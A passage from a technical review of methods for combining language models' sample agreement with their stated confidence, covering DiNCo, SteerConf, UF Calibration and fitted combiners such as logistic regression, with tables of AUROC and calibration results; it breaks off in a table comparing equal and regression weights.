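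The gains are also only loosely related to the correlation. As the number of samples rose from two to eight, the gain from adding agreement to stated confidence fell from 0.108 to 0.070 in mathematics, but only from 0.044 to 0.037 in STEM and from 0.045 to 0.044 in the humanities.

### Whether a long chain of thought makes resampling redundant

Before running their tests, Del and colleagues set out a reasonable argument that combining sample agreement with stated confidence would not work for reasoning models. With ordinary models, drawing more samples reveals alternatives that a single short answer leaves out. A reasoning model may already cover those alternatives within one chain of thought by trying several approaches, comparing candidates and rechecking its steps. If its stated confidence already reflects them, sampling another chain should add little new information.

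The best support for this view comes from *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025), which compared six reasoning models with non-reasoning counterparts built on the same base models, using six datasets of trivia and harder multiple-choice questions. The reasoning models had better-calibrated stated confidence in 33 of 36 comparisons. Higher accuracy does not fully explain this result. On one set of factual questions, the reasoning model GLM-Z1 was less accurate than its counterpart GLM-4 (57% against 64%), but its stated confidence better separated correct from incorrect answers (AUROC of 0.721 against 0.643).

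Yoon and colleagues also cut chains of thought short at various points and asked the models for an answer and a confidence. Calibration in reasoning models improved steadily as the chain went on, but non-reasoning models showed no such trend. Removing the passages where a model explored alternatives or revised its reasoning made calibration markedly worse, so exploration within a chain does affect the confidence the model states at the end.

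Reasoning also seems to make agreement less informative. Del and colleagues ran gpt-oss-20b at low and high reasoning effort and compared the two at equal token counts. Agreement was a much weaker signal at high effort, while stated confidence stayed strong. Althoubi found a smaller effect by switching reasoning on and off in two Qwen3 models, which changes nothing else about them. The table gives the AUROC of agreement over eight samples.

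| Model | Questions | Reasoning on | Reasoning off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | MATH-500 | 0.918 | 0.952 |
| Qwen3-8B | Four other benchmarks | 0.805 | 0.869 |
| Qwen3-32B | MATH-500 | 0.939 | 0.956 |
| Qwen3-32B | Four other benchmarks | 0.830 | 0.893 |

A likely reason is that reasoning makes a model's wrong answers more alike. On MATH-500, two wrong answers by Qwen3-8B to the same problem matched 51% of the time with reasoning on and 38% with it off. Wrong answers also matched more often with reasoning on in all ten comparisons of model size and benchmark. The drop in AUROC was less consistent, since agreement had a higher AUROC without reasoning on only three of the five benchmarks.

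These results show that one stated confidence is more useful, and a repeated sample less useful, when the model reasons at length. But agreement is not redundant once the stated confidence is known. In the main experiment, with two samples, adding agreement improved on stated confidence for every model on every task.

*Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models* (Gu, De and colleagues, 2026) suggests why one long chain does not replace a second attempt. It compared independent samples with repeated answers in one conversation, where the model could see its earlier answers. Independent samples led to higher accuracy in competition mathematics and programming. Neither majority voting nor the longer input fully explained the difference. The better explanation was that models explored less once they could see an earlier answer. They thought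 for fewer tokens and sometimes returned the same solution word for word. On one AIME problem, Qwen3-14B gave 147 as both its seventh and its eighth answer, using nearly the same flawed argument, when the right answer was 735.

These repeated answers came in separate turns, so the result applies only by analogy to a single chain of thought. *First Try Matters* (2025) examined single chains from eight models. Between 17% and 48% of the tokens came after the first candidate answer, but this later reasoning raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points. Much of the apparent reconsideration seems to confirm an answer the model has already reached.

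Reasoning models can also have trouble recovering from early mistakes. *ParaThinker* (2025) had a 1.5-billion-parameter model continue from the first 100 to 1,600 tokens of its own wrong solutions to AIME problems. The longer the flawed opening, the less often the model recovered. A second, independent sample starts without that opening and can take another route, so disagreement between the two provides information that the first may not contain. Larger models may recover more easily.

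### Models, answer formats and calibration

The three models have between 8 and 30 billion parameters, and the experiment did not include the larger commercial models that most people use. Some comparisons on other models have not favoured the combination. Fifteen of the 17 tasks were multiple choice and the other two had numerical answers, so exact matching could show whether two samples agreed. With free text, failing to recognise one sample as a paraphrase of the other would halve their measured agreement.

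Del and colleagues deliberately left out calibration measures and reported only AUROC, so their results do not support reading the combined score as a probability.

When two samples disagree, the score can't be read as the probability that the answer is right. If the question has one right answer, at most one of the samples is right, so an answer picked at random from the two is right at most half the time. With a stated confidence between 0.8 and 1, the equal average gives that answer a score between 0.65 and 0.75. Choosing the sample with the higher stated confidence might do better than a random pick without more sampling, but turning the score into a reliable probability would still require a set of questions with known answers.

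## Checking stated confidence against rival answers and reworded prompts

Averages and weighted votes use the model's stated confidence even when it is inflated. Two methods from 2025 try to correct it first, without labelled answers, and then combine it with agreement. Distractor-Normalized Coherence (DiNCo) has the model rate competing answers as well as its own. SteerConf repeats the question with instructions that push the model towards caution or boldness. An older, related method, UF Calibration, works only on questions with a fixed set of answers. Wang and Zhang class all three as hybrid methods, a group that did well under most conditions in their benchmark.

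### Dividing by the confidence in rival answers

If several answers exclude one another, at most one can be right, so their probabilities should add up to no more than 1. *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors* (Wang and Stengel-Eskin, 2025) uses this constraint in a method called DiNCo. Suppose a model rates its own answer at 0.9, then generates two incompatible rivals and rates them at 0.6 and 0.3. DiNCo divides the answer's rating by the total, which gives 0.9/1.8 = 0.5. It then averages this result with sample agreement, weighting the two equally. If agreement is 0.8, the score is 0.65. Without the division, it would be 0.85.

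Wang and Stengel-Eskin attribute the excess to suggestibility. A model that knows little about a subject may believe a claim more readily just because the claim appears in its prompt. In their example, a model that doesn't know who Kang Ji-hwan is assigns 60% both to the claim that he was born in 1980 and to the claim that he was born in 1990. Either rating looks reasonable alone, but a model that knew the year would reject at least one of the claims, so high ratings for incompatible answers are a sign of guessing.

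The model has to rate each answer in a separate call. If it saw all the answers together, it could make its ratings add up to 1 by simple arithmetic, which would hide the inconsistency.

Dividing by the total assumes that suggestibility multiplies all the related ratings by about the same factor, 1.8 in the example. If it instead added the same amount to each rating, the correction would subtract a third of the 0.8 excess from each of the three, leaving the answer's rating at 0.63 instead of 0.5.

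Real lists of rivals contain duplicates and rewordings, so DiNCo uses a language-inference model to weight them. For an answer with rating c and rivals with ratings cᵢ,

repaired confidence = c / max(1, c + Σ cᵢuᵢxᵢ).

The uniqueness weight uᵢ is 1 divided by the sum of the probabilities that each rival on the list, including rival i itself, entails rival i. If the model listed the rival rated 0.6 twice in different words, each copy would get a weight of about one half and the total would stay at 1.8. The weight xᵢ is the probability that the rival and the answer contradict each other, averaged over both orders. It is close to zero for a rival that only rewords the answer. The maximum keeps the stated confidence unchanged when the total is below 1, so the repair can lower a confidence but never raise it.

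In an extreme case, GPT-4.1 answered that a Tunisian mufti had served for 2 years, when the right answer was 3. When asked about each number from 1 to 10 separately, it stated 100% confidence in eight of them and 80% in the other two. Dividing by the total of these confidences reduced its confidence in 2 from 100% to 10%.

### Guesses and misconceptions

Wang and Stengel-Eskin tested the suggestibility explanation by having Qwen3-8B rate ten candidate answers to each of 1,000 TriviaQA questions. If the model is more suggestible when it is unsure, the ten ratings should add up to more on questions it gets wrong than on those it gets right. The total should be lower if the model recognises its ignorance, and about the same if its errors are firm misconceptions. The mean and median totals were both higher on the questions it got wrong, and the same pattern appeared for GPT-4.1 on SimpleQA, a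 set of short factual questions chosen to be hard for leading models. However, the distributions overlapped, with totals above 1 on many questions answered correctly and near zero on some answered wrongly.

The repair can therefore penalise right answers. Qwen3-8B was asked what a character in a James Bond film kept in her cello case, and it answered "a gun" with a stated confidence of 1.00. It also gave 1.00 to a bomb and to a stash of drugs, and 0.92 to a set of keys. The division lowered its confidence in the gun to 0.17, although the answer key lists "a machine gun".

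Dividing by the total does not lower a model's confidence in a firm misconception. If the model rates its wrong answer at 1 and every rival at 0, the total is 1 and the confidence stays at 1. If all the samples repeat the error too, DiNCo gives it a score of 1. The method can catch a repeated error only when the model also finds other answers plausible.

DiNCo can also underrate correct answers when a question has several. If a model gives ibuprofen and acetaminophen 0.9 confidence each as headache drugs, and the language-inference model treats them as contradictory, both scores fall to 0.5. Sample agreement is already low on such questions, so DiNCo would add to that problem.

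### What the division and the samples each add

In their main experiments, Wang and Stengel-Eskin used P(True), which requires token probabilities, instead of a stated number. For the open-weight models, they found rivals by beam search, which keeps the most probable distinct answers instead of drawing them at random. Each method whose compute use can vary had a budget of ten. DiNCo split this into five rivals and five samples, while tests of only one part of DiNCo used ten rivals or ten samples. The table shows AUROCs on 1,000 questions per dataset, except for SimpleQA, where they left out 86 questions for both models because Gemini returned no output on them. BioASQ contains biomedical questions.

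| Questions | Model | P(True) | P(True), repaired | Agreement | DiNCo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | Qwen3-1.7B | 0.720 | 0.806 | 0.780 | 0.835 |
| TriviaQA | Llama-3.2-3B | 0.826 | 0.845 | 0.808 | 0.864 |
| TriviaQA | Gemma-3-4B | 0.702 | 0.791 | 0.713 | 0.817 |
| TriviaQA | Qwen3-8B | 0.817 | 0.853 | 0.785 | 0.879 |
| TriviaQA | Qwen3-32B | 0.862 | 0.880 | 0.741 | 0.863 |
| BioASQ | Qwen3-32B | 0.801 | 0.828 | 0.727 | 0.822 |
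| SimpleQA | GPT-4.1 | 0.644 | 0.729 | 0.750 | 0.786 |
| SimpleQA | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.617 | 0.662 | 0.748 | 0.762 |

The division improved the ranking in all eight rows. Combining the repaired confidence with agreement beat the better of the two in six rows, by 0.014 to 0.036. In the other two rows, both for Qwen3-32B, the repaired confidence was so much better than agreement that averaging them equally made the ranking slightly worse than repaired confidence alone.

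The gain in calibration was larger. DiNCo's ECE was lower than that of either part in seven rows. For GPT-4.1, for example, it was 0.089, compared with 0.164 for the repaired confidence and 0.220 for agreement. An average can have a lower ECE than both of its parts when one tends to be too high and the other too low. Qwen3-1.7B was the exception, with an ECE of 0.084 for the repaired confidence and 0.177 for DiNCo.

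With Qwen3-8B on TriviaQA, agreement over 100 samples still did worse than DiNCo, despite using 7.6 times the compute. At every compute budget tested, a mixture of samples and rivals did better than using the whole budget on either one, and any share of samples between a quarter and three quarters worked about equally well. Agreement alone does worse partly because it leaves many ties. Even with 100 samples, 17% of question pairs had the same agreement, compared with 0.2% for DiNCo.

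The language-inference weights were essential. Without them, the AUROC of Qwen3-8B's repaired confidence fell from 0.853 to 0.778, below the 0.817 of P(True) with no repair. The unweighted total counts paraphrases of the answer as rivals, so dividing by it penalises answers that the model can word in many ways.

Wang and Stengel-Eskin do not report an equal average of agreement and *unrepaired* confidence, so we can't tell from the table how much the division contributes once agreement is in the score. Under the bell-curve model used earlier, the contribution could be small. For Qwen3-8B, the best average of the two unrepaired signals would have an AUROC of about 0.88 if they were uncorrelated among right answers and among wrong ones, and 0.84 if the correlation were 0.5, compared with 0.879 for DiNCo. Wang and Stengel-Eskin also tested a vote weighted by P(True), which ranked answers worse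 than plain agreement in six of the eight rows.

DiNCo also applies to longer texts. In a test on biographies of 183 people, it scored each factual claim separately and measured agreement by how far other sampled biographies supported the claim. Adding the repaired confidence to agreement hardly changed how well the scores ranked claims, with AUROC going from 0.771 to 0.767 for Qwen3-8B and from 0.787 to 0.793 for Gemma-3-4B. It lowered ECE from 0.162 to 0.076 for Qwen3-8B and from 0.197 to 0.172 for Gemma-3-4B.

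### DiNCo without token probabilities

A user with only black-box access can ask the model for a list of candidate answers and then for its stated confidence in each. Wang and Stengel-Eskin tested this black-box version on SimpleQA, and it ranked answers worse than sample agreement alone.

| Model | Agreement, AUROC | Repaired confidence, AUROC | DiNCo, AUROC | Agreement, ECE | DiNCo, ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
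| GPT-4.1 | 0.750 | 0.607 | 0.605 | 0.220 | 0.161 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.748 | 0.595 | 0.697 | 0.170 | 0.079 |

Calibration improved for both models, but with GPT-4.1 the combination ranked answers no better than the repaired confidence alone. The repaired confidence must have varied enough to dominate the average without carrying much information, because if it had barely varied, the combination would have kept agreement's ranking. DiNCo's agreement also came from five samples instead of ten, but that alone is unlikely to explain a drop of 0.145.

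DiNCo can work with stated percentages. On TriviaQA, it scored AUROCs of 0.791 to 0.857 on the four smaller models when it used a stated percentage instead of P(True) but kept beam search, higher than agreement in every case. The failure on SimpleQA may come from the way the model listed its rivals, from the harder questions or from how these two models state confidence. The experiments do not separate these causes.

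### Pushing the model towards caution or boldness

SteerConf varies the instructions about confidence instead of the answers. Zhou, Jin and colleagues (2025) described an early form of the method in *Calibrating LLM Confidence with Semantic Steering* and later presented it at the NeurIPS conference as *SteerConf*. The model answers each question five times, with prompts that range from very cautious through neutral to very confident. The most cautious prompt tells it to give low confidence on almost all answers.

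The very cautious prompt lowered GPT-3.5's mean stated confidence by 15 to 26 percentage points, depending on the task, while the very confident prompt raised it by at most 5. The moderately confident prompt slightly lowered it on all seven tasks. Zhou and colleagues conclude that only strong wording reliably changes stated confidence, which may be why Xiong and colleagues had seen little effect from milder instructions.

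SteerConf multiplies three quantities:

score = μ × 1/(1 + σ/μ) × agreement.

Here μ is the mean of the five stated confidences and σ is their standard deviation. The middle factor measures how stable the confidence is under pressure and equals 1 when all five numbers are the same. Agreement is measured for the majority answer.

Suppose the very cautious prompt produces a confidence of 0.7, the other four each produce 0.95, and four of the five responses give the same answer. Then μ is 0.9 and σ is 0.1, so the stability of confidence is 1/(1 + 0.1/0.9) = 0.9. The score is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.65.

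### Products compared with averages

Each factor in this product is at most 1, so the score cannot exceed the mean stated confidence. Lowering a mean confidence of 0.9 to a score of 0.65 helps if such answers are right 65% of the time, but it understates their reliability by 0.25 if they are right 90% of the time. More generally, if two signals each equal an answer's true probability p of being right, their average is p but their product is p², which is 0.64 when p = 0.8.

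A low value also affects a product much more than an average.

| Agreement | Stated confidence | Average | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.65 | 0.30 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.05 |

In the last row, the model states high confidence in an answer that the samples almost never repeat. The average is an uninformative 0.5, while the product is close to zero. For the second and third rows, the average ranks the unanimous answer with low stated confidence above the one with middling support from both signals, and the product reverses that order. A low value for either signal is enough to make the product low. The product is therefore better than the average at flagging repeated errors with low stated confidence, provided that the low confidence is justified.

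However, a wrongly low score does more harm when the scores are multiplied than when they are averaged. If every sample had repeated the answer "a gun", averaging its repaired confidence of 0.17 with an agreement of 1 would have given 0.59, but multiplying them would have given 0.17. A language-inference model that fails to recognise paraphrases could cause the same problem by making the agreement score too low.

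SteerConf's results for LLaMA 3 fit this analysis closely. The table compares the ECE of a single answer's stated confidence with that of SteerConf, both using a chain of thought on LLaMA 3 70B.

| Task | Stated confidence | SteerConf |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.050 | 0.061 |
| Sports understanding | 0.077 | 0.110 |
| Business ethics | 0.078 | 0.136 |
| Object counting | 0.087 | 0.027 |
| StrategyQA | 0.118 | 0.043 |
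| Date understanding | 0.137 | 0.100 |
| Professional law | 0.228 | 0.033 |

SteerConf worsened calibration on the three tasks where calibration had been best and improved it on the other four. It improved calibration on all seven tasks for GPT-3.5, whose ECE had started above 0.2 on every task. For GPT-4, it improved calibration on five tasks and worsened it on date understanding and business ethics, where ECE had been below 0.07.

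### How much SteerConf adds to agreement

Comparing SteerConf with a single stated confidence doesn't isolate the effect of the product, because SteerConf also uses five responses. Zhou and colleagues' preprint doesn't test removing any of the three factors, but it compares the full method with plain agreement over five samples for GPT-3.5 on five tasks. SteerConf had a mean AUROC of 0.754 against 0.730 for agreement, and a mean ECE of 0.117 against 0.187. Agreement had the higher AUROC on GSM8K and law. Its averages match those Xiong and colleagues published earlier for GPT-3.5. Their weighted vote reached a mean AUROC of 0.745, only 0.009 below SteerConf, and is a simpler combination.

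Even SteerConf's lead over agreement depends on an unusual way of choosing the answer. SteerConf returns the response whose stated confidence is closest to the final score, rather than the majority answer. In the five-response example, the score of 0.65 is closest to the 0.7 from the very cautious prompt, so SteerConf returns that prompt's answer even if the other four responses disagree with it.

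This rule lowered GPT-3.5's accuracy over seven tasks from 64.9% with the neutral prompt to 61.4%. In a revised version of the paper, Zhou and colleagues also tried returning the majority answer, which raised accuracy to 66.8% but lowered the mean AUROC from 0.751 to 0.721. The AUROC probably fell because the first rule tends to return the very cautious prompt's answer when the score is low, even if that answer is in the minority. Such answers are often wrong, and giving wrong answers low scores raises the AUROC. On the five tasks used for the comparison with plain agreement, the majority version has a mean AUROC of 0.723, slightly below agreement's 0.730, but its ECE of 0.123 is still clearly better than agreement's 0.187.

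For GPT-3.5, the product improved calibration but not the ranking of majority answers. All three models in these experiments date from before 2025, and newer models may respond differently to the prompts.

### Replacing the chosen option

*Calibrating the Confidence of Large Language Models by Eliciting Fidelity* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2024) introduces UF Calibration, another way to test a multiple-choice answer against its rivals. The method replaces the text of the option the model chose with "All other options are wrong" and repeats the question. A model with high confidence in its first answer should choose the same letter. If it switches to another option, the method removes that option and repeats the question until the model picks the replacement text. The chain of choices, such as A, then C, then D, shows how easily the model switches away from its first answer.

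Each option in a chain gets twice the weight of the one after it, and the weights add up to 1. An option's fidelity is its average weight over the chains, which count in proportion to how often the samples gave each chain's starting answer. The final score is

(1 − uncertainty) × fidelity,

where uncertainty measures how evenly the sampled answers spread over the options, from 0 if they are unanimous to 1 if every option is equally common.

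Suppose eight of ten samples choose A and two choose B, out of four options. The uncertainty is 0.36. If the model keeps A when tested but switches from B to A, the fidelity of A is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 1/3 = 0.87, and its score is 0.64 × 0.87 = 0.55. If the model also switches from A to B, the fidelity of A drops to 0.6 and its score to 0.38.

With LLaMA-2-13B, the full method had an average ECE of 0.076 over four datasets, compared with 0.349 for plain agreement. Removing the uncertainty factor raised the ECE to 0.156, but that version still partly used agreement, since fidelity also depends on how often each answer occurred. Removing fidelity raised the ECE to 0.668, but the remaining uncertainty factor describes only the question, so it gives every option the same score.

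The product was again less suitable for a model that was already well calibrated. GPT-4 Turbo answered 93% of the questions correctly on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, where ECE was 0.127 for UF Calibration, 0.080 for stated confidence and 0.067 for agreement. Stated confidence was also better calibrated than UF Calibration on two of the other three datasets.

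## Learning the combination from labelled answers

The formulas described so far fix in advance how agreement and stated confidence combine. With a few hundred questions whose answers are known, a user can instead estimate how much each signal should count. The user runs the language model on those questions, records both signals and whether each answer was right, and fits a small model that turns the signals into a probability. The small model can then score new answers that have no labels.

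### Fitting a logistic regression

The simplest common choice is logistic regression, which adds weighted signals on the log-odds scale. A probability p has log-odds ln(p/(1 − p)), so 0.5 becomes 0 and 0.95 becomes about 2.94. Stated confidence c is converted to its log-odds, L, which gives proper weight to a change from 0.95 to 0.99, where the odds rise from 19:1 to 99:1. Agreement A can be left unconverted because it often equals 1, where the log-odds are infinite.

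Let U be 1 when the samples are unanimous and 0 when they split. With coefficients invented for illustration, the combiner might be

log-odds of being right = −3 + 3A + 0.3L + 0.5UL.

The last term is an interaction that gives L a weight of 0.8 when the samples are unanimous and 0.3 when they split. The table applies the formula to answers with five samples.

| Agreement | Stated confidence | Equal average | Fitted probability |
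|---|---|---|---|
| 5/5 | 0.95 | 0.975 | 0.91 |
| 5/5 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 3/5 | 0.95 | 0.775 | 0.42 |
| 3/5 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.23 |

In the first row, the log-odds are −3 + 3 + 0.8 × 2.94 = 2.36, or a probability of 0.91. Raising stated confidence from 0.50 to 0.95 adds 0.41 to the probability of a unanimous answer but 0.19 to that of a split one. Of the two middle rows, the equal average ranks the split answer slightly higher, while the regression ranks the unanimous one higher. An interaction like this would suit a language model that tends to express doubt about its repeated errors. If the model is just as confident in those errors as in its right answers, the fitted coefficients on L should be closer to zero for unanimous answers.

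Fitting means choosing the coefficients that make the observed labels most probable. Most software also penalises large coefficients to limit overfitting, in which a model fits chance patterns in the labelled sample that don't recur in new answers.

A stated confidence of 100% has infinite log-odds, so the user has to cap it. With the coefficients above, a cap of 0.99 gives a unanimous answer a probability of 0.975, and a cap of 0.999 gives it 0.996. Some models output a confidence of 100% for most of their answers, so the choice of cap can noticeably affect calibration.

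### Why an average of calibrated scores is not calibrated

Suppose that right and wrong answers are equally common and that two calibrated signals each give an answer a probability of 0.8, or odds of 4 to 1. If the signals vary independently among right answers and among wrong ones, multiplying their odds gives 16 to 1, a probability of about 0.94, whereas averaging their probabilities gives 0.8. If both signals rest on exactly the same evidence, the second adds nothing and 0.8 is correct.

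If two signals are independent, their log-odds L₁ and L₂ combine as L₁ + L₂ − L₀, where L₀ is the log-odds that an answer is right before seeing either signal. This is a logistic regression with both coefficients equal to 1 and an intercept of −L₀. If the signals share all their evidence, the coefficients add up to 1 and the intercept is zero. Fitting the coefficients therefore estimates how much the signals overlap, which an average cannot do.

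Ranjan and Gneiting (2010), in *Combining probability forecasts*, state the general result: any non-trivial weighted average of distinct calibrated forecasts is uncalibrated. A short calculation shows why. Let y be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, let p₁ and p₂ be calibrated scores, and let q = wp₁ + (1 − w)p₂. Because p₁ is calibrated, the mean of yp₁ equals the mean of p₁², and the same holds for p₂. Expanding the products then gives

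mean of q(y − q) = w(1 − w) × mean of (p₁ − p₂)².

If q were calibrated, the left side would be zero, but the right side is positive whenever the two scores differ. Since q and y have the same mean, y − q must tend to rise with q, so high averages are too low and low averages are too high. This error grows as the two scores disagree more. According to the review *Forecast combinations* (2022), averages can likewise become under-confident as the individual forecasts grow more diverse.

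To correct this, Ranjan and Gneiting pass the average through a fitted curve, the cumulative distribution function of a beta distribution. If both parameters are 3, for example, an average of 0.8 becomes 0.94 and 0.2 becomes 0.06.

The theorem assumes that the inputs are calibrated, but language models' stated confidence usually isn't. When both signals are too high, their average is also too high, though the pull towards the middle may offset some of the excess. A user can't tell from theory alone whether a particular average will be too high or too low.

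### Correcting the scale without changing the order

A user who already has a combined score q can recalibrate it with labelled answers. Platt scaling, a standard method, fits a logistic regression with q as its only input:

log-odds of being right = a + bq.

This recalibration has only two numbers to estimate, so it needs few labels. As long as b is positive, a higher q always gives a higher probability, so the ranking and the AUROC don't change. In the table above, it could not move the unanimous answer at 0.75 above the split one at 0.775. Changing their order requires access to the two signals separately.

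UQLM, an open-source Python toolkit, computes a weighted average of any set of confidence scores but does not correct the scale of the result. By default, it uses the components of BSDetector (*UQLM*, 2025). Users can keep the default weights, set their own or tune them. To tune them, Bouchard and Chauhan search for non-negative weights that add up to 1 and maximise AUROC on graded answers. They then choose a cut-off for accepting answers, or tune the weights and cut-off together. Maximising AUROC favours weights that rank correct answers above incorrect ones, but it does not make the scores match how often answers are correct.

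*When Do Supervised UQ Ensembles Improve LLM Hallucination Detection?* (Chauhan, Gyanchandani and Bouchard, 2026) compared this tuned average with logistic regression and two methods based on decision trees. The table shows results for Gemini 2.5 Flash with up to 700 labelled answers per dataset. BigMath and OpenR1 contain mathematics problems, and DROP tests reading comprehension.

| Dataset | Answers right | Tuned average, AUROC | Logistic regression, AUROC | Tuned average, ECE | Logistic regression, ECE |
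|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigMath | 94% | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| OpenR1 | 89% | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| DROP | 84% | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| HotpotQA | 93% | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| SimpleQA | 31% | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.42 | 0.08 |

On SimpleQA the two methods rank answers equally well, but the average is off by 0.42 and the regression by 0.08. The average does well where the model is nearly always right, probably because the average is high everywhere. GPT-4o shows the same pattern. The average had an ECE of 0.30 on BigMath, where GPT-4o answered 40% of the questions correctly, and 0.03 on HotpotQA, where it answered 93% correctly.

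Across four language models and eight evaluation sets, the best of the four combiners had the lowest ECE in 29 of 32 cases. This is weak evidence that combining signals helps, because Chauhan and colleagues did not use the same labels to recalibrate each single signal, which they could have done with Platt scaling.

### Black-box combiners

The full combiners in that study also used token probabilities. On the five short-answer datasets, Chauhan and colleagues trained a second set of combiners without token probabilities. The inputs they class as black-box are seven measures of agreement over ten samples, such as exact match and the spread of meanings, and one self-assessment on a six-step scale from 0 to 1.

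The best black-box combiner had a higher AUROC than the best black-box signal in 19 of 20 cases, and the average gain was 0.028. This comparison is fairly strict because the researchers picked the single signal after seeing its test results, though they also picked the best of four combiners. They describe black-box combiners as nearly as effective as full ones. That seems generous, since the full combiners scored 0.033 higher on average, which is more than black-box combiners gained over single signals. For Gemini 2.5 Flash on OpenR1, the black-box combiner scored 0.785 and the full one scored 0.902.

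Some of the black-box gain may come from combining seven measures of agreement rather than from the self-assessment. No experiment tests this by removing the self-assessment. On BigMath, the three models whose self-assessments had an AUROC of at least 0.70 gained 0.040 to 0.052 from combining, while GPT-4o, whose self-assessment had an AUROC of 0.59, gained 0.012. But GPT-4o had its largest gain, 0.059, on HotpotQA, where its self-assessment had an AUROC of only 0.61. Combining the agreement measures probably produced much of that gain.

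Bouchard and Chauhan's earlier experiments on Gemini 1.0 Pro were less favourable. They graded their tuned average by its F1 score, the harmonic mean of the share of accepted answers that are right and the share of right answers accepted. The average beat the best black-box signal on GSM8K (0.62 against 0.58), tied with it on two datasets and fell slightly behind on three. They also tried logistic regression but dropped it because most of its inputs outperformed it. They give no further details, so it is hard to say why logistic regression worked well a year later. Newer language models or a better-tuned penalty on the coefficients could explain the difference.

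### Combining signals to grade students' answers

*Confidence Estimation in Automatic Short Answer Grading with LLMs* (Cong, Hahn and colleagues, 2026) provides a useful test because it recalibrates the single signals with the same procedure as the combination. The open-weight model gpt-oss-20b marked 4,562 students' answers to science questions as correct or incorrect, and 70.4% of its marks matched the human ones. The researchers used a tenth of the answers for fitting and the rest for testing.

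Their combiner takes five inputs:

- the confidence the model stated in its mark;
- agreement between that mark and further marks sampled at five temperatures from 0.2 to 1.0;
- the token probability of the mark, relative to the alternative;
- the semantic variation among similar student answers;
- the length of the student's answer.

To compute semantic variation, Cong and colleagues convert the answers in the fitting set into vectors and group the similar ones. They then measure how mixed the human marks are within each group, using entropy scaled from 0 to 1. A group with five correct answers out of ten gets 1, and one with nine gets 0.47. A new answer gets the value of the nearest group.

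Token probability is the only input that requires more than black-box access. Semantic variation and length require no access to the language model, but semantic variation requires human marks. Token probability was also the weakest single signal, so leaving it out might make little difference, though the paper does not test this.

The combiner is a random forest that averages the predictions of 500 decision trees, followed by Platt scaling. Trees can learn interactions without anyone specifying them. The forest predicts whether the student's answer is correct, so the researchers first reversed the confidence signals for answers the model had marked incorrect, turning a confidence of 0.9 in that mark into 0.1. The table shows the results, including the largest gap in any single bin, which measures the worst miscalibration.

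| Score | Brier score | ECE | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.194 | 0.051 | 0.259 |
| Token probability | 0.218 | 0.096 | 0.221 |
| Agreement | 0.186 | 0.029 | 0.279 |
| Combined, without semantic variation | 0.172 | 0.066 | 0.155 |
| Combined, with semantic variation | 0.138 | 0.044 | 0.100 |

Combining the model's own signals and answer length lowered the Brier score by 0.014 compared with agreement alone. Adding semantic variation lowered it by another 0.034, so about 70% of the total improvement came from a feature that does not measure the model's confidence. Agreement alone still had the lowest ECE, which suggests that the combinations improved the Brier score by better separating correct from incorrect answers.

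With the full combination, setting aside the least certain 40% of the marks raised accuracy on the rest from 70.4% to about 90%. Some of this gain may have come from the forest predicting marks itself rather than from better confidence estimates. It learned from about 456 human marks, so it can give a low score when its own prediction conflicts with the language model's mark. Each group's entropy is also fairly distinctive, so the forest could learn from it which groups human graders had mostly marked correct.

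The researchers did not test a combination of only agreement and stated confidence, and they used one language model and one dataset. They also drew the fitting and test answers from the same pool, so the groups fitted the test answers well, but answers to new questions might not fit any of the groups.

### Moving a combiner to new questions

Ha and Vo (2025), in *Toward Better Generalisation in Uncertainty Estimators*, studied how a fitted confidence model performs on an unfamiliar dataset. They trained random forests on 4,096 internal activations of Llama 2 7B or Mistral 7B, then added four or five data-agnostic features, which have the same interpretation on every dataset. The added features were token probabilities and entropies, so the study did not test sample agreement or stated confidence.

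Adding the features improved accuracy in predicting whether answers were right in 33 of 36 transfers between datasets, and AUROC in 32. For Llama 2 trained on a reading-comprehension set and tested on TriviaQA, AUROC rose from 0.669 to 0.782, close to the 0.796 that activations alone reached when trained on TriviaQA itself. But ECE got worse in 30 of the 36 transfers, and in the TriviaQA example it nearly doubled, from 0.082 to 0.154. Given that increase, it is hard to accept Ha and Vo's view that the differences in ECE are negligible.

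Ha and Vo suspect that the features fail to help when they get too little weight in the forest. The evidence for this is mixed. With Llama 2 on SWAG, a set of commonsense questions, the activations dominated the forest. When forests trained on SWAG were tested on other datasets, adding the features lowered AUROC from 0.547 to 0.522 on the knowledge test MMLU, but raised it from 0.520 to 0.553 on the reading-comprehension set RACE. A combiner that uses only agreement and stated confidence should transfer better than one built on activations, because it doesn't have thousands of dataset-specific inputs that could outweigh those two, but this argument rests on analogy.

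Chauhan and colleagues provide more direct evidence. They trained combiners on one dataset and tested them on another from the same domain, such as two sets of mathematics problems. The transferred combiner beat the best single signal in 23 of 28 cases, tied in two and lost in three. Its AUROC was never more than 0.03 below that of a combiner trained on the target dataset. They did not test transfer between language models or between domains, such as from mathematics to factual questions.

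Those results concern ranking, and probabilities are likely to transfer less well. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 93% of HotpotQA questions correctly but 31% of SimpleQA questions. Suppose the signals were distributed the same way among right answers in both datasets, and likewise among wrong ones. Scores from a combiner trained on HotpotQA would still reflect prior odds of 0.93 to 0.07, when the odds on SimpleQA are 0.31 to 0.69. Correcting for this would lower a score of 0.9 to 0.23. The correction would not change the ranking, so AUROC would not reveal the problem. If the assumption holds, an estimate of accuracy on the new questions is enough to correct the intercept. If the signals are distributed differently among right or wrong answers, the other coefficients need refitting too.

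### Fitted weights or equal weights

Psychologists have found that fitted weights are not always better than equal ones. Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, compared equal weights with regression weights tested on cases not used to fit them. The table gives the correlation between each method's predictions and the outcomes.

| Prediction | Cases | Predictors | Equal weights | Regression |
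|---|---|---|---|---|
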